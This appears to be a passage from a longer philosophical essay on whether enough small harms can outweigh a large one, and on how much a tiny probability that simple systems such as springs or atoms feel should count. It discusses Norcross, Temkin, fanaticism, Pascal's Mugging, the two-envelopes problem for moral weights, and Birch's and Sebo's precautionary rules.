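Many philosophers think we should accept that enough small harms can outweigh a large one. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross 1997) argues for this through a series of comparisons. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but surely enough headaches are worse than one sprain. Enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through more serious injuries, until some number of mutilations is worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than a death. For Norcross, who is a consequentialist, it would then be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent that many headaches.

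Norcross thinks that most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. One might object that nobody can identify the people the higher limit kills. Norcross replies that a governor who destroys a city would be no less guilty if the explosion made it impossible to tell who had still been alive.

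Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues for a similar conclusion from small risks. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of dying, since the risks would kill about five people on average. It is also better for five million people each to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for a day. Five million headaches are therefore worse than one death. This argument is persuasive for people, who do accept tiny risks to get rid of headaches, for example by driving to a pharmacy. It doesn't extend to springs, because springs don't make choices between discomfort and a risk of a human death.

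Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption and that the comparison with speed limits is dubious. The argument also needs a chain that reaches headaches in a finite number of steps. If the steps got smaller and smaller, enough of each harm could outweigh the one before it without the chain ever reaching headaches. The chain from a human to a spring is finite, so it doesn't have this weakness. If just over a thousand individuals at each of its five links outweigh one at the link above, the argument implies that about 10¹⁵ springs outweigh one human.

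Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin use similar chains to argue that "better than" isn't transitive. One chain starts with a very long life containing two years of torture. In the next life, the pain is slightly less intense but lasts twice as long, and so on until the pain is only that of a hangnail. Each life seems worse than the one before. After 24 doublings, the hangnail lasts for more than 32 million years, but Temkin thinks this would still be better than the two years of torture. If he is right about every comparison, each life is worse than the one before, yet the last is better than the first.

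Norcross doubts that anyone can judge the final comparison. Two years out of 32 million is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes out of eighty years. He also criticises Temkin's explanation of the comparison, which gives two years of torture a badness of 7 and any amount of hangnail pain a badness between 0 and 1. If every life in the series is worse than the one before, the scores must keep rising from 7, so they can't end up below 1. The same objection applies to a cap on the springs' suffering. Anyone who wants to keep transitivity and still put the human above every number of springs has to say where the scores stop rising.

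Denying transitivity has awkward practical consequences. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver can send it down one of three tracks. It will kill one person on the first, break a million people's legs on the second, and cause ten billion mild headaches on the third. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better. This is less of a problem for limited aggregation, which can keep the ranking of outcomes transitive and let only the choice of whom to help depend on the available options. Tomlin points out that even a utilitarian might give a prize to A over B, B over C, and C over A, if C would be especially upset about losing to A.

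Someone who grants that springs feel a little, and wants a complete ranking of outcomes, can therefore give up transitivity, accept a break between two neighbours in the chain, or let enough springs outweigh the human. For human injuries, accepting the sum seems to me the least bad option, because people who have had both a sprained and a broken ankle can tell us roughly how the two compare. The lower links of the spring chain lack this support, because nobody has felt both what an insect feels and what an eight-neuron network feels, and the ratio of a thousand to one is just a guess.

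Such comparisons may have no answer, in which case the chain doesn't show that some number of springs outweighs a human. But the human wouldn't take priority either. Norcross notes that if an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, then both options are permissible when the two are incomparable. A rescuer could permissibly relieve the human, or relieve the springs and leave the human in pain.

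## How much should a small chance that simple systems feel count?

Being almost certain that simple systems feel nothing doesn't end the spring argument, because a very large number of systems can make up for a very small chance. Suppose that a certain kind of simple system has a probability of 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion, of feeling anything. Suppose also that each one would feel 10⁻¹⁰ as much as a human does, and that there are 10³⁰ of them. The expected total is then

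10⁻¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10⁸

or as much feeling as 100 million people have.

### Expected value

Clatterbuck explains in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* that the expected value of an action is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action with a one in ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives, although it will save either fifty people or nobody. The figure of 10⁸ isn't a possible outcome either, because if identical systems either all feel or all don't, the true total is zero or 10²⁰ humans' worth.

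The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. It also lists four major challenges to the theory: unbounded value, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. All four challenges apply to the gamble on simple systems.

Only one of the three numbers in the calculation, the 10³⁰, has evidence behind it, and only for some systems. 10³⁰ one-gram springs would weigh about 170 times as much as the Earth, but a hundred tonnes of steel contain roughly 10³⁰ atoms, each of which returns to its place after a small disturbance. Chemistry supports this count of atoms but doesn't settle whether each atom counts as a separate subject.

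The 10⁻¹⁰ depends on a scale for comparing a human's feeling with an atom's, which nobody has. The 10⁻¹² is no better founded. People usually get small probabilities by counting cases, as with lottery tickets, or by combining known failure rates, as with aircraft parts, but nobody has a record of simple systems that shows how often they feel. Someone who says "one in a trillion" probably means "extremely unlikely" and could as easily have said 10⁻²¹, which would reduce the expected total to a tenth of a human.

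Still, a critic can't choose a probability just because it is small enough to avoid the problem. A probability of 10⁻²¹ is the chance of winning three lotteries in a row, each at odds of one in ten million. Given how little anyone knows about consciousness, it is hard to justify that much confidence in any theory of it.

### Fanaticism

Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is the view that a tiny chance of something good enough can be better than a guaranteed benefit. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it more exactly as the view that, for any probability p above zero and any finite benefit u, there is some larger benefit U such that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than a guarantee of u. Expected value theory implies this if benefits have no upper limit, since U only has to be greater than u/p.

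In *Summary*, Harris describes a donor with £1,500 who can either pay for mosquito nets that will very probably save a life or support an attempt to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue far into the future. The second project is probably physically impossible, but it would be worth so much if it worked that its expected value may be higher. Many people find it absurd to choose it on such a slim chance.

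Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it because rejecting it has several implausible consequences. One is that people have to turn down attractive trade-offs. Suppose a rescuer can either spare one person an hour of agony for certain or take a 99 per cent chance of sparing a million people the same agony. Nearly everyone would take the chance. Suppose the offer is then repeated, each time reducing the remaining chance by one per cent and multiplying the number of people by a million. After about 2,750 steps, the chance is one in a trillion. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, this last option is better than certainly sparing one person. To avoid that conclusion, the rescuer must at some point refuse to give up one per cent of the remaining chance for a million times the benefit.

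Such a refusal makes a tiny difference in probability matter more than any difference in the stakes. Wilkinson argues that the alternative is to rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently, for instance by choosing differently when every prize is a thousand times larger.

Rejecting fanaticism can also make choices depend on past lives that they can't affect. Suppose someone caps total value, so that each further benefit counts for less the more value the world already contains. Whether a gamble is worth taking may then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Someone who doesn't know how well the Egyptians lived may even be sure that, whatever historians discovered, the gamble would then seem preferable, yet not prefer it now. According to another *Summary* of the paper, these historical objections assume totalism, but the overall argument doesn't rely on expected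 value theory.

Even if Wilkinson is right, it doesn't follow that the steel atoms outweigh a person. Under fanaticism, some benefit is large enough to justify taking a one in a trillion chance of getting it, but 10²⁰ humans' worth may not be enough. To get from one human to 10²⁰ in 2,750 equal steps, the stakes need to grow by only 1.7 per cent at each step. A cautious rescuer might well prefer certainly sparing 1,000 people to a 99 per cent chance of sparing 1,017. If all 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were at stake, the growth would be about 6 per cent per step, which would make the gamble more tempting but is still much less than a factor of a million. Ranking the atoms above a person requires expected value theory or something close to it.

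### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, takes the opposite view and recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his examples is the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins £2 if heads comes up on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds £1 to the expected winnings (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so they are infinite. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore pay everything they own to play, even though half of all games pay only £2.

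Another example is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical benefit in return for someone's wallet. However unlikely the promise is to be true, the stranger can always name a benefit big enough to outweigh the low probability. Monton objects that people who follow expected utility will, with high probability, needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". If they ignored every probability below one in a billion, they could keep their wallets and disregard the tiny chance that springs feel.

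Such a cutoff has problems of its own. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that what the cutoff excludes depends on how one describes the world. Suppose someone gives a probability of 10⁻¹² to each of 10,000 rival theories on which springs feel. Each theory falls below a cutoff of one in a billion, but the chance that one of them is true is 10⁻⁸, which is above it. The cutoff also ignores differences between the risks below it. A risk of 10⁻¹⁰ is treated like a risk of 10⁻²⁰, and a risk to one spring like the same risk to 10³⁰ springs. Someone who uses the cutoff and gives a probability of 10⁻¹² to springs feeling wouldn't pay a penny for a ticket that pays a trillion pounds if they do, although its expected value is £1.

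Anyone who ignores small probabilities also needs a way to avoid concluding that nobody will win an ordinary lottery. In a fair draw with a trillion tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is far below the cutoff, yet one of them will win.

A more promising approach is to ask where a probability comes from. A lottery ticket's one-in-a-trillion chance of winning comes from counting the tickets, while nothing comparable supports giving the same probability that a spring feels. One could therefore take the ticket's chance seriously and disregard the spring's, although the numbers are the same. But this approach needs a standard for how much evidence is enough.

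### Two envelopes

The calculation at the start also uses human welfare as its unit, and choosing a different unit can reverse the answer. In the two-envelopes problem, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and someone picks one at random. If it contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain ½x or 2x, for an average of 1.25x. Switching therefore seems worthwhile, but after the switch, the same reasoning favors switching back.

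Ackermans (2025) attributes some versions of the paradox to ignoring that the unit of measurement can vary. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, then x is $10 when switching wins $10 and $20 when switching loses $10, so "half of x" and "twice x" are multiples of different amounts.

Something similar happens with moral weights. Suppose an insect is worth either one human or 10⁻⁵ of a human, with equal chance.

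| Unit | If they are equal | If the insect is worth 10⁻⁵ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect's value, in humans | 1 | 0.00001 | About 0.5 |
| Human's value, in insects | 1 | 100,000 | About 50,000 |

A human is worth about two insects when value is measured in humans, but about 50,000 insects when it is measured in insects. Someone choosing between helping one human and helping a thousand insects should therefore help the insects on the first calculation and the human on the second.

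Tomasik's essay *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering, compares two elephants with one human. In the example, each elephant matters either as much as the human or, based on an old estimate of its neurons, a quarter as much. Tomasik thinks the problem has a solution if the doubt is about facts. Suppose someone has already decided to measure pleasure by the activity of certain brain cells. They know the human's score is 1 but think the two elephants together could score ½ or 2. The elephants' average score is 1.25, so they take priority over the human.

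If the doubt is about values, Tomasik thinks there is no such solution, because no fact determines how to scale one moral theory's values against another's. Suppose one theory says that two elephants matter half as much as a human, and another says that they matter twice as much. If the human's value is set at 1 in both theories, the elephants' average value is 1.25. But multiplying all the first theory's values by 1,000 doesn't change any of its recommendations, and the averages are then 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants.

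Tomasik's preferred alternative is a moral parliament, in which each theory is like a faction that bargains with the others over resources. A faction with one per cent of the votes would get roughly one per cent of the resources, whether it represented 10¹⁵ springs or 10³⁰. A faction with 10⁻¹² of the votes would get about £1 out of a trillion. Tomasik adds that the two-envelopes problem doesn't arise for someone who has already fixed an exchange rate between human and atomic suffering. For that person, the huge number of atoms still counts in full.

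Later writers have defended measuring welfare in human units. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, argues that people know from experience how bad a pricked finger feels, and that learning how their neurons compare with a chicken's wouldn't change this. The human unit stays fixed while the animal's value varies, so it makes sense to average in human units but not in animal units. Shiller is defending that project, which estimated welfare ranges for animals, assumed hedonism, and treated its remaining doubts as mostly factual.

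St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, reaches a similar conclusion and adds a problem with using animals as the unit of moral value. If a chicken might have no moral value, measuring a human's value in chickens could mean dividing by zero, so the average across the possibilities is infinite or undefined. The same would be true if the unit were a spring.

Shiller's critics object that aliens could use the same reasoning in reverse. If humans and aliens are each equally likely to be worth half or twice as much as the other, humans will favour aliens and aliens will favour humans. Lukas Finnveden imagines someone who has lost all memory of what experience is like. This person has no reason to prefer helping a human or an alien, so they would accept a penny to switch from helping the alien to helping the human. After feeling something again, they would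 pay two pennies to switch back, predictably losing a penny. St. Jules replies that no human is in this position, because people start from their own experience.

The reply is reasonable, but it may not help someone who wants to ignore springs. The expected value of each system is 10⁻¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻²² of a human's, so 10³⁰ of them still add up to the value of 10⁸ humans. The main call for restraint comes from Shiller, who advises caution about very distant species and wouldn't simply extend the method to non-biological systems.

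### What the doubt is about

Whether it makes sense to multiply by a probability of 10⁻¹² depends on what someone is unsure about when they doubt that springs feel. If feeling is something beyond a system's function, as Chalmers thinks, there may be an unknown fact about whether a spring has it. Multiplying then makes sense in principle, even if nobody knows which probability to use.

Functionalists usually have a different kind of doubt about springs. Physicists know in great detail what springs do, so the doubt is mainly about which functions should count as feeling. According to Shiller, Tomasik and Carl Shulman think such questions are partly about values, because physical facts alone don't determine which states to call suffering. Shiller thinks this view fits doubts about insects better than doubts about chickens. It fits doubts about springs better still. A caterer who can't decide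 whether a hundred wraps count as sandwiches doesn't have fifty sandwiches on average, and doubt about what counts as feeling likewise doesn't give an average number of springs that feel.

However, people can also discover what a word applies to. St. Jules compares feeling with water. People once knew water by how it looked and behaved, then found out that ice was the same substance, so the world contained more water than they had thought. If "feeling" similarly refers to whatever underlies human pains and pleasures, research could show that insects have it too, and it would make sense to assign a probability to that. Nobody has found anything in springs that could be this shared basis, apart from very general features such as returning to rest.

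Expected value calculations are especially risky when we are unsure how to count subjects. A box of a hundred springs has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets of springs. If each subset feels 10⁻¹⁵ as much as a human does, a one in a trillion chance that every subset counts gives the box the same expected value as over 1,200 people. St. Jules faces the same problem with brains, since a small chance that every overlapping group of neurons counts could make one whale matter more than all living humans. He treats whether to count every group as a matter of moral uncertainty, and thinks it would be far too fanatical to let that small chance set priorities.

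Whether to decide by summing welfare is a moral question. Someone might be 99 per cent confident in limited aggregation, on which no number of springs can outweigh a person, and give totalism 1 per cent. Multiplying the springs' total by 0.01 assumes that both theories measure value in totalism's units. Tomasik compares this to asking how many units of utility a rule against stealing is worth. The answer could be 5, 100 or infinity, and nothing in the rule determines which.

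Shiller thinks that similar theories can sometimes share a unit. If two forms of hedonism value pleasure for the same reasons, but one also values autonomy, their agreement about pleasure can fix a common scale. Shiller acknowledges that this might favour theories on which more things have value, since more is at stake if they are true, but isn't sure that this would be a mistake. A common scale would be harder to fix for totalism and limited aggregation. They may agree about how bad one person's pain is but disagree about whether small claims should count against it at all.

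### Rules for precaution

Two recent rules avoid much of this arithmetic by asking which beings deserve precautions. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, uses "sentience" for the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A system is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence supports a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short is an "investigation priority" if more research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

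The theories of sentience that Birch considers realistic range from those that require brain structures found only in primates to those that require a midbrain or something that does a similar job, such as the central complex in insects. All adult vertebrates and adult insects are candidates for sentience, along with octopuses and crabs. Spiders and nematode worms are investigation priorities. Single cells are neither, and springs clearly aren't either. Birch says that being unable to rule out sentience is too low a bar, because everything would pass it, and warns that discussing every theory with a very low probability would derail practical decisions.

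Sebo (2024) uses a lower threshold, on which a being deserves at least some consideration if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering morally. Sebo leaves open whether a chance of one in a million is enough, and takes seriously the possibility that plants and microbes qualify. The chance can also reflect moral doubt, for example about whether agency without sentience is enough to matter morally.

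At a probability of 10⁻¹², a spring is a billion times below Sebo's threshold. But someone would have to include springs if they gave even one chance in a thousand to either the thin definition of feeling, on which returning to rest is enough, or the view that tending towards a state is a morally important kind of agency. Sebo's rule therefore excludes springs only for people who are very confident that such views are wrong, while Birch's excludes them without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. This makes Birch's rule more stable, but it also depends more on his judgement about which theories are realistic.

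Critics have questioned that judgement. Lakhany argues in a 2026 commentary that Birch can't both stay neutral between theories of consciousness and guide action. Birch allows that reasonable people can believe all living things are conscious, but his practical criteria exclude plants. Lakhany says that if Birch included all living things, his framework would give no practical guidance, and if he requires the usual scientific evidence, he has already favoured some theories over others. Springs aren't alive, so even the broader standard would exclude them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why Birch calls plant consciousness speculative but doesn't say the same of the view that a midbrain is enough for consciousness.

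They also point out that the advice to be cautious leaves open which mistake to avoid. Someone most worried about hurting fish will restrict fishing on weak evidence, while someone most worried about limiting people's freedom will wait for strong evidence. Żuradzki likewise asks Birch to distinguish more clearly between forms of risk aversion. People who agree on the probability that springs feel will draw opposite conclusions if some most fear overlooking vast suffering and others most fear wasting effort.

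A precautionary rule can give simple systems far more weight than multiplying their possible welfare by the chance that they feel. Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, contrasts this expected value principle with a precautionary one that treats beings of uncertain sentience as sentient. Without a minimum probability of sentience, the precautionary principle would count the simple systems as equal to 10²⁰ humans instead of 10⁸. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say that a one in a trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming that the harm will occur. They add that possible harms can exclude each other, so nobody can consistently assume all of them.

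### What would help a spring?

Springs raise that problem because a stretched spring might be suffering or enjoying itself. If the two are equally likely and equally strong, letting go of one spring has an expected value of zero, and so does letting go of 10³⁰ of them. In that case, the expected total of 10⁸ humans' worth of feeling gives nobody a reason to act.

But for someone who multiplies probabilities by stakes, the two chances cancel out only if they are almost exactly equal. If the chance that stretching feels bad is 50.1 per cent and the chance that it feels good is 49.9 per cent, the difference is 0.2 per cent of 10⁸, or 200,000 humans' worth.

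The thin definition makes distance from rest unpleasant, but it could just as easily make being stretched pleasant, with the pleasure fading as the spring returns. Both versions predict the same movement, so a defender of the definition can't rely on it to argue that the chances are far from equal. With animals, there is independent evidence of which states are unpleasant. A rat will give up food to avoid a shock, and learns to stay away from where it happened. A spring makes no such trade-offs, and at a given stretch it pulls back in the same way whatever happened before.

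If compression feels pleasant to springs, a person should stay in bed, but even knowing that it feels bad wouldn't settle where they should sleep. A mattress supports a 70-kilogram person with a total force of about 700 newtons. Floorboards would push up with the same force, and they also bend slightly and spring back. Moving to the floor therefore wouldn't reduce the discomfort if it is proportional to force, but would if it is proportional to stored energy, because stiff boards bend less and store less energy under the same load.

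Birch accepts that people might find good evidence that dust mites are sentient and still decide that no proportionate measure could help them. When there is too little evidence to design precautions, he recommends more research instead of guessing what might help. Researchers can study how the brains of insect larvae develop and what the larvae avoid. But it is hard to think of an experiment on a spring whose result would depend on whether being stretched felt good, bad or like nothing.
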